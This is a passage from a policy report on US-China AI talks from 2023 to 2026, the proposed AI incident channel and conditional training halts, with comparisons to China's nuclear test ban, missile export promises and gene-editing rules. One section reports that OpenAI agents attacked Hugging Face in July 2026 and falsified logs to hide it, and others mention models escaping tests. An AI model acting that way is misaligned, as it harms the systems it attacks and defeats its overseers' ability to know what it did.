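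If this reading is right, Beijing would have much more reason to refuse a low cap on compute than a ban on building superintelligence. China's government has not made superintelligence a public goal, but a low cap would also hurt the factories, hospitals and shops that AI Plus is meant to serve.

### Could the Party stop its laboratories?

The Communist Party has stopped powerful companies before. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the finance company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. In July 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the taxi service Didi, days after it listed in New York. That month they also banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children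 in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.

Investors lost more than a trillion dollars during this campaign, and no company could stop it in court. The Party was willing to accept such losses, but not indefinitely. By the spring of 2022, with the economy slowing, Chinese leaders were promising to support technology companies again. The Party had also aimed the campaign at businesses it considered financially risky or socially harmful, while continuing to favour chips and AI. In February 2025 Xi invited both Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

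More recent cases involve AI itself. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents. Manus had already moved to Singapore, but Chinese authorities still reviewed the sale on security grounds, and the companies had to reverse it.

Stopping frontier research would in some ways be easier than policing millions of apps. Only a handful of Chinese companies can train frontier models, and they need large data centres that officials can find. Military laboratories and local governments that have invested in AI companies would be harder to restrain. But if Beijing ordered a halt, China's main developers would very probably obey.

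The same power makes a Chinese promise harder to trust, because a government that can halt a laboratory without passing a law can restart it just as quietly, or move the work to a military institute. Anyone with a phone or a brokerage account could see the curbs of 2020 and 2021, but foreign governments would need to see inside data centres to check a halt to AI work. The objection that China could not stop its developers is weak, but it is much less certain that its leaders would choose to stop them and let others check.

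### Two rivals that Washington overestimated

American governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and that fear helped start the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the main research. German scientists never got a reactor to work. In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg that showed how far behind they were. The Manhattan Project carried on, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the German threat had gone.

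After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it might have as many as 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". In September 1961, a new estimate based on satellite photographs put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, which meant the United States was ahead.

The two examples were chosen because the fear in them was exaggerated, so they cannot show that fear of China is exaggerated. Americans have also underestimated a rival. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. Both kinds of error came from guessing at a rival's intentions and progress without being able to observe them.

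The United States continued its atomic bomb and missile programmes after learning that its rivals were behind. It dropped two atomic bombs on Japan nine months after discovering in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb, and it deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years after 1961, when satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles. By then the laboratories, the air force and their supporters in Congress had their own reasons to continue. Even if Washington got good evidence that China was not racing to superintelligence, American developers would still be racing one another.

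## US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Neither China nor the United States has promised to limit the development of its AI models. The table lists the six main meetings in their talks on AI, all between presidents except the one in Geneva.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Who put it in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Both, China more vaguely |
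| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing new | Neither |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI again | China |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions made with AI | Neither |

### From Woodside to Lima

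When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, they agreed only to start talks on AI. They did not announce a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads, which newspapers had reported they would. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) compared the official statements and found the Chinese one vaguer. The White House wrote that both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI, while Beijing listed AI among other subjects for cooperation.

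The talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China sent officials from six bodies, including its foreign, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, according to the *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The day before the talks, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States wanted China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already promised that humans would make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

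At the first US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva, American officials raised the misuse of AI by China and others, and the Chinese side complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, then turned to export controls. But according to China's own account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. Geopolitechs found very little consensus and no concrete result.

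Six months later, in Lima, Xi accepted much of what the United States had asked for in Geneva when he and Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's shift is a small counterexample to the claim that nothing changes its course.

The promise covers only the final decision. Either country can still use AI to interpret radar signals, pick targets or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide. The promise doesn't limit the weapons themselves either, so China could keep adding warheads at its recent pace without breaking it. China had about 500 warheads in early 2024, up from 410 a year earlier, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal, according to estimates cited by RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore.

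### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after Geneva. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested.

Claude Mythos Preview revived American interest in talks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model alarmed both governments, and that the two had quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Meanwhile, the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that such a model could exploit, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

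Just before the visit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for talks, saying that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and that criminals could misuse a model wherever its developer was based. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks as a State Department official, was more wary and doubted that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", which suggests that China was behind because it lacked chips, not by choice.

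Bessent said the United States aimed to use the talks to write its own best practices and values into the rules and then roll them out to the world. He also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and at least $17 billion a year in other farm purchases, but does not mention AI. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2023, by contrast, the American government had given the fuller account of what the two sides had agreed on AI.

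### Washington, September 2026

The next talks were part of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, met Bessent and the American trade representative in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end of a report on trade. The officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

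Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time the two governments' official accounts nearly matched. Both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue seventh of the eight results. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

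The clearest difference was over what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's list still uses "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not say it would use it.

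Trump gave two accounts of what China wanted. Before the summit, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If the second account is right, China asked for restraint and the United States refused. But no Chinese account mentions such a request, and Trump also said that the two sides had spent little time on the subject. In public, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

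Each government can easily check whether the other attends a dialogue, but it is much harder to check whether the other reports its incidents, because the most important reports would be about accidents that the receiving government had not noticed.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, in a speech in New York, Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups as possible subjects (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). In these areas, each government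 can make itself safer by learning from the other, without asking it to scale back AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a new understanding that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

Neither government put the understanding on human control of military AI in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention military decisions. Trump spoke more loosely of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans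 in charge of military AI*).

Even Bessent's two phrases set different limits. The first would require a human to take part in military decisions, including an automatic gun's decision to shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The second would probably allow the gun to fire alone, because firing it is hardly a major military action. The difference matters because both countries' armed forces want to act faster. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide before its enemies do.

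Inspectors would struggle to check either version, because a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. Both countries had declined to sign the declaration on military AI in A Coruña nine months earlier, so an unwritten understanding may be the most either would accept.

The United States did not offer China more access to chips in return for this promise. Three days before the summit, it had restricted China's use of chips rented abroad, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He also treated the military understanding as separate from the race for better models, in which he said the United States must stay ahead.

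Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has published a proposal on AI for that meeting.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but most of the work remains. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The published accounts of Shenzhen did not include these details.

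The channel depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments, but the rules requiring this are still patchy. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is too slow for an attack in progress, and a state office does not conduct foreign policy. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This rule covers an attack on a Chinese network, but perhaps not a model that escapes from a test without damaging anything.

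Companies may also take time to discover what their own models have done. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even under a perfect reporting law, another government would have received no warning in the week after the attack.

Neither government has published a threshold for warnings. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would count under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's, because it did little damage. A low threshold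 would produce many reports and reveal more about each country's research, but a high one would leave out the near misses from which both could learn most.

Whoever receives a warning must be able to understand it and reach people with authority. Triolo wants technical staff to receive warnings, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents. The other side must also be willing to answer. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

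Secrecy is another obstacle. A useful warning might explain which weakness an agent exploited, but the other government could then exploit the same weakness. One solution would be to send a short notice first, naming the networks at risk, and to share technical details only after the developer has fixed the weakness. Triolo thinks the channel could help even in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

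Honesty matters as much as speed when governments warn each other of accidents. Suppose an agent from one country shuts down a hospital in the other, and the victim's government sees a 30 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that governments send a warning after 90 per cent of accidents, and falsely claim an accident after 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. After a warning, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.63), or about 5 per cent. If no warning comes, it rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. If governments lied after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, a warning would lower the chance only to 22 per cent.

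A working channel between the two governments makes silence look suspicious. If a company takes a week to find out what its AI agents did, the other country may conclude in the meantime that it was attacked deliberately. The governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that "we do not know yet" is an acceptable first message.

### A Chinese proposal on when to stop training

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed going further than either government has. He wants the two countries to agree on shared terms for AI risks, including when developers should slow or halt training.

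This would be a conditional limit. Each country would agree in advance to interrupt its work after certain events or test results, but neither would give up anything today. How much this restricted developers would depend on the condition. A rule to halt after any escape from a test environment, for example, would have stopped OpenAI in July 2026, while a rule that applied only to an agent copying itself across the internet might have stopped nobody so far. Because American companies lead, they are likely to reach most danger signs first, so a conditional limit would tend to bind them before Chinese companies. That could make the idea attractive in Beijing and unpopular in Washington.

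An agreement to stop training would also need more verification than the incident channel, because each side would have to know what the other's unreleased models can do and whether training had really stopped. But negotiators could begin with definitions, which require no inspections. American and Chinese testers would have to agree on what counts as loss of control before they could agree on when it should halt training.

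CICIR's ties to the security ministry make the proposal more interesting than an ordinary academic's, but the Chinese government itself has not offered such a limit. Bessent's plans for the dialogue do not include one either.

### Why Beijing changed its approach

Chinese officials treated loss of control as theoretical in 2024, but Xi raised human control of AI at both autumn summits in 2026. Part of this apparent change was on the American side, since Xi seems to have wanted an emergency line in 2023 and the Trump administration let the talks lapse before reviving them. Xi's message was also not new, as China had called for AI to always remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, seven months before the Geneva talks.

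The best evidence of a real change comes from inside China. In May 2026 the government's policy on AI agents listed loss of control as a risk, and in September a senior internet regulator warned about models escaping from tests. Officials have little reason to burden Chinese companies with such concerns just to please Washington. The alarm over Mythos is also consistent with a real change, though Beijing would worry about a powerful American cyberweapon even if it stayed under control.

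Trade probably helps explain the timing of the talks. Diplomats and technology officials represented China in Geneva, while the vice-premier for trade led the Chinese side in New York. The Washington summit also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a two-month extension of the trade truce. RSIS had warned after Geneva that neither country could fully separate AI from the rest of the relationship. In 2026 this connection may have encouraged talks, since a modest AI dialogue required little of China and helped keep the trade negotiations friendly.

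American pressure is a weaker explanation. The chip controls were already in force when the Chinese delegation complained about them in Geneva, and they did not produce an agreement there. Bessent believes the American lead brought China to the talks. According to Asia Times, however, Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

China also gains status from talking to the United States as an equal. In May its foreign ministry described the two countries as the leading AI powers. Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that in June the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between them. A dialogue gives China this recognition without limiting its developers. The Geneva talks did the same, so status alone cannot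 explain the change.

What China would accept depends on which of these motives is strongest. A government worried about losing control of AI might accept a limit that held back its own developers if it trusted the checks, while one seeking status or calmer trade relations would agree only to meetings and warnings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

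The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and China still reports its AI accidents, China is probably talking in large part because it is concerned about safety.

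## When China gave way before: nuclear tests, missile exports and gene editing

Negotiators have asked little of China in talks on AI so far, so the talks are a poor test of what it would give up. Older cases are a harder test. Since the early 1990s China has stopped openly testing nuclear weapons, cut back its missile exports and made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. Foreigners had pressed for each of these limits, but the pressure took different forms, and China kept some of its promises much better than others.

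### The nuclear test ban

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in March 1992. It had long condemned the treaty as unfair, but joining required little of it, because the NPT lets China and the four other countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. Chinese leaders said in June 1991 that they were considering membership, according to Evan Medeiros's *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002). They were then trying to end the isolation that followed the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

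A ban on nuclear tests was a bigger demand. Talks on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in 1994, and *Ascending Order*, a book on how rising powers seek status, calls China the biggest potential spoiler. Chinese officials had traditionally seen test bans as a ploy by the larger nuclear powers to preserve their advantage. They had some reason to think so, because designers use data from old tests to check their computer models, and a ban is therefore hardest on a country that has tested little. China carried out only 45 tests in all, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,030 by the United States before it stopped in 1992.

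China kept testing once or twice a year during the negotiations, although the United States, Russia and France had all announced pauses (Rebecca Johnson, *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice*, 2013). Western analysts believe that it was finishing smaller warheads for a new generation of mobile missiles. It held its last acknowledged test on 29 July 1996, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. By then China had less to lose from the ban than it would have had in 1994. Eric Arnett of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms-control policy, but also noted that better missiles had become more important than better warheads.

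Reputation mattered too. Most countries had no nuclear weapons and wanted a nuclear test ban. France broke its own pause in testing with six tests in 1995 and 1996, which drew much of the anger away from China. Once those ended in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. It would have taken the blame if it had blocked the treaty, but India was blamed instead because it refused to sign.

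China faced little material pressure to stop testing. Japan and Kazakhstan condemned the tests but imposed no economic sanctions, according to Medeiros, although Japan suspended most of its grant aid in 1995. The United States may also have offered a reward. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article, repeats a New York Times report that the American defence secretary, William Perry, offered China technology for simulating tests on computers if it signed. That would have made up for part of what China lost by stopping, but a second-hand report is weak evidence.

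In the talks, China wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for economic purposes, such as digging canals. It also wanted to remove the clauses that let members monitor one another through on-site inspections and their own satellites and sensors. China eventually gave up all these demands, according to SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts*, but it did obtain a rule requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve any inspection.

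Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until both ratify it, so nobody can yet demand an inspection under it.

Of the three limits, the test ban restricted China's own military most, so it is the closest comparison to a limit on frontier AI. But China could safely stop testing once it had warheads good enough to deter an attack, because a working warhead stays useful even if a rival builds a better one. An AI model that is good enough today may be of little use against next year's models, so a government would have no obvious point at which to stop. Compliance would also be harder to check, because seismometers that can detect a nuclear test can't detect a training run.

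### The alleged test of 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared tests with yields equal to hundreds of tons of explosive. According to GMA Network, he accused the Chinese military of hiding its tests by "decoupling", which usually means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

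China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused the United States of making up excuses, Michigan Public reported. Four months earlier, Trump had said the United States would start testing again. On 11 February the ministry urged Washington to keep to the moratorium.

The physical evidence is slight. An American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the magnitude of the explosion at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The organisation that monitors the test ban recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day at its station in Kazakhstan, StratNews Global reports. Its head, Robert Floyd, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion, according to Guyana Inquirer's *No evidence to support US claim China conducted nuclear blast test* (2026). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear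 Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that no other government had confirmed the charge, though it fitted what some independent experts already suspected.

A rough calculation shows why the dispute is hard to settle. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotonnes).

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. In ideal conditions, decoupling can make an explosion look about 70 times smaller, so the true yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. The monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The recorded signals could therefore have come from a muffled test of the size DiNanno described, from a tiny explosion or from no bomb at all. Inspectors might find out which by visiting the site, but they have no right to do so until the treaty is in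 force.

If the charge is true, China has broken the ban only where others can't check. A cap on computing power for AI training would have a similar weakness, because developers could carry out runs too small for inspectors to notice.

### Missile exports

The United States pressed China harder over missile sales than over nuclear tests. In 1987, the United States and six allies wrote the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) without China's involvement, as voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

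The first dispute was about Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which China had sold to Iran. In October 1987 one of them hit an American-flagged tanker, and the Reagan administration stopped easing its limits on high-technology exports to China. According to Medeiros, the Chinese foreign minister, Wu Xueqian, denied the sales even after an American official showed him satellite photographs of missiles and a ship at a Chinese port, and of the same ship unloading in Iran. In March 1988 Wu publicly promised that China would keep Silkworms from reaching Iran, and Washington lifted the restriction.

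That same month the Americans learned that China had sold Saudi Arabia about 30 DF-3 missiles, with a range of 2,650 kilometres, for around $3 billion. This time the United States tried a reward. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, went to Beijing in September 1988, where Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, vaguely assured him that there would be no more such sales to the Middle East. Carlucci told him that the United States would let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. China charged $15 million to $30 million per launch, so it would have needed 100 to 200 launches to earn as much as from the Saudi sale. But Deng also wanted American military technology, which was probably worth more to him than the launch fees.

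Promises and breaches followed one another for the next 14 years.

| Date | What China promised | What the United States did in return | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | To follow the MTCR's guidelines, in a letter | Lifted sanctions imposed in June 1991 | 34 M-11 missiles reached Pakistan that November |
| October 1994 | The same, in a joint statement | Lifted sanctions imposed in 1993 | Chinese companies kept helping Pakistan's missile programme |
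| November 2000 | Not to help anyone build missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to issue export rules | Waived sanctions and reopened satellite licensing | A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of parts in early 2001 |
| August 2002 | Published the export rules | Welcomed them but kept the sanctions of September 2001 | The United States sanctioned Norinco, a state arms company, in 2003 |

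Some of the trouble came from loose wording. China described the M-11 as able to carry 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just inside the MTCR's range limit, but with a lighter load of 500 kilograms it could probably fly more than 300 kilometres. When James Baker, the American secretary of state, negotiated the 1992 promise, the Chinese side insisted on writing that it "intends to observe" the guidelines rather than "will observe" them. Baker told Congress that the promise covered the M-11, but years later he told Medeiros that it probably had not. The unwritten understanding on military AI reached in Shenzhen leaves even more room for this kind of dispute.

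In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China left talks on limiting arms sales to the Middle East. The M-11 missiles arrived in Pakistan two months later, though China had probably already planned the delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service report *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

The pressure had some effect. In the 1980s Chinese companies sold complete missiles to several countries, but by 2002 they mostly supplied parts and know-how to a few, chiefly Pakistan and Iran. By 2006, companies that the United States had sanctioned were asking for American training in export control, which the Congressional Research Service takes as a sign that the sanctions had hurt them. But in 2011 Norinco and two other companies tried to sell $200 million of arms to Muammar Gaddafi's government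 in Libya, despite a United Nations embargo. The United States sanctioned the Chinese trader Karl Lee or his companies 14 times between 2004 and 2014 for supplying Iran's missile programme, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. According to a later Congressional Research Service brief, *China*, the country has agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) but still does not belong to it.

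Washington held back its strongest penalties. After the Norinco finding in 2003, American law called for restrictions on other Chinese imports, which could have affected an estimated $12 billion of trade. The Bush administration waived the restrictions for a year, kept extending the waiver and made it permanent in 2007. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States would punish individual companies but not China's wider economy.

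These promises covered only what China sold abroad. China lost money and influence as a result, but it could keep building missiles for its own army. The nearest equivalent in AI is a limit on exporting powerful models, like the one Beijing drafted in October 2026, rather than a limit on training them.

Missile shipments are also easier to spot than training runs. Even so, the United States took eight years to rule that complete M-11s had reached Pakistan, a finding that exposed China to sanctions under American law. When it did so, in 2000, it waived the sanctions in return for another promise from China. A government that doesn't want to act on a breach may be slow to declare one, which could weaken an AI agreement however good its inspections were.

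### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their children. Many scientists considered this unacceptable while the risks were poorly understood. Within a day or so, more than 100 Chinese researchers condemned He's work in an open letter. The organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong, where he presented his results that week, called it irresponsible.

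He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because Chinese ethics rules from 2003 forbade what he had done but set no criminal penalty. A year later, the legislature made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison.

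In July 2024, China issued an ethics guideline that calls all clinical research on heritable gene editing "irresponsible and not permitted" at present (Wang, 2024, *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing*). Joy Zhang counts it as at least the fourth national version of the ban in a few years (2024, *China's ethics guidelines*, BioNews). The ban may not be permanent, since Zhang also points to language about leaving "an opening" for future clinical research.

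The Chinese government had several reasons to enforce this standard. Heritable gene editing offered it little military advantage, and doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child. The rule also left laboratory research on embryos legal, so Chinese biologists could keep competing with foreign ones. No other country permitted the practice openly, so China did not fall behind by forbidding it. The offender was also a single scientist who had embarrassed the authorities, rather than a state company or an army laboratory.

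Foreign governments hardly had to press, because Chinese scientists already shared the standard. They publish in the same journals as their foreign colleagues, attend the same conferences and often trained at the same universities. A researcher who ignores the standard risks losing the recognition that makes the work worthwhile.

He Jiankui's desire for fame also helped to expose the breach. Very few people knew of his experiment until he was ready to announce it, but he could become famous only by making it public. An AI developer has no such reason to reveal a forbidden model, since it could secretly sell the model's work or use it to speed up research. Frontier AI also has obvious commercial and military value. The Chinese response to gene editing is therefore a useful guide only to narrow AI limits that sacrifice little of that value, such as a ban on releasing models that copy themselves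 across the internet. AI researchers in both countries could agree on such a rule before their governments did.

### Pressure, standing or belief

Scholars disagree about why China accepts such limits. In his book *Reluctant Restraint*, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy played a large and lasting part in changing China's export policies. This diplomacy used rewards, such as satellite launches and presidential visits, and penalties, such as sanctions and public criticism. In his earlier thesis, he distinguishes changes that probably would not have happened without the United States from those it only sped up or deepened.

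In *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston asks why a state would cooperate when doing so does not serve its material power. He studied Chinese diplomats in international security bodies between 1980 and 2000 and examined three processes. In mimicking, newcomers to an institution copy other members to get by. In social influence, they change their behaviour to win approval or avoid shame, without changing their minds. In persuasion, they come to believe that the institution's rules are right.

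These explanations imply different conditions under which a promise would fail. A government that limits itself for a reward has reason to stop when the reward ends. One that mainly wants approval may comply in public and cheat in secret. One that believes in the limit should keep it even when it gets no reward and nobody is watching.

Rewards and penalties best explain China's promises to limit missile exports. China made the promises when it wanted something from Washington, and Chinese companies kept testing the limits. Medeiros finds that Chinese officials widely regarded some of the promises as political favours that depended on relations with the United States. They never fully accepted that selling missiles was wrong, and asked why American sales of fighters to Taiwan were any better.

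China was better at keeping its promises about nuclear exports. In October 1997 it promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and a few months later President Clinton put into effect a 1985 agreement that allowed American companies to sell reactors to China. Some contacts with Iran later caused concern, but over two decades China moved from rejecting the rules on nuclear exports to supporting them. Medeiros attributes part of the difference to China's having come to accept the case against spreading nuclear weapons. American rewards seem to have worked best when China already partly agreed with the rule.

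The test ban is harder to explain by rewards, since the only large one on record is the doubtful offer of simulation technology. Social influence fits better, because China dropped one demand after another in front of countries whose approval it wanted, and signed alongside the other nuclear powers. If it did test secretly in 2020, that also fits social influence better than persuasion. But reputation and material interest are hard to separate, because a government with a bad reputation may also find it harder to get loans and technology. After 1989, China wanted to recover both its good name and its access to loans and technology.

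These explanations suggest different policies for AI. If rewards and penalties matter most, the United States should offer something China values, such as chips, and withdraw it if China breaks the agreement. If standing matters most, China would be more likely to accept a limit once most other countries had accepted it and its own refusal stood out. Beijing has tried to win over developing countries with its new AI organisation, so their opinion might matter. But for now China loses little standing by rejecting a slowdown that the American president also rejects.

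### The limits China refuses

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day the United States called for a broader treaty that would include China, GDN Online reports. China has turned down such invitations for years, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. In July 2020 its chief arms-control official, Fu Cong, said that China would gladly join if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

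American officials reply that the old limits make no sense while China is expanding its arsenal so quickly. But China's arsenal is still much smaller. In early 2024 it had an estimated 500 warheads to America's 3,708, and a freeze would have kept it at about 13 per cent of the American level. China would have needed about 36 years to catch up if it had kept adding 90 warheads a year, as it did the year before.

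Equal cuts would also put China at a disadvantage. If a surprise attack destroyed nine-tenths of China's 500 warheads before China could launch them, it would have 50 left for retaliation. If both countries had first cut their arsenals by half, China would have only 25 left, while the United States would still have had 1,854 before the attack. Inspections are also riskier for the weaker side, because each hiding place inspectors learn about holds a larger share of its force.

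China was also the weaker side when it accepted the test ban, so weakness alone does not explain its refusal to cap warhead numbers. The ban let it build as many warheads as it liked from designs it had already tested, while a cap would have stopped it from building the force it wanted.

In this respect, frontier AI is more like warhead numbers than nuclear tests. A freeze at today's level would keep China six to nine months behind, and equal percentage cuts in computing power would keep its share as small as it is now. A common ceiling would suit China better. Its largest training runs have used about a fifth of 10²⁶ calculations, while American developers have already passed 10²⁶. A worldwide cap at that level would let China catch up while forcing the United States to wait. Beijing might well accept that cap, but Washington probably would not. They could agree more easily on a ceiling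 well above what either has reached, though at first it would slow nobody down.

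## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

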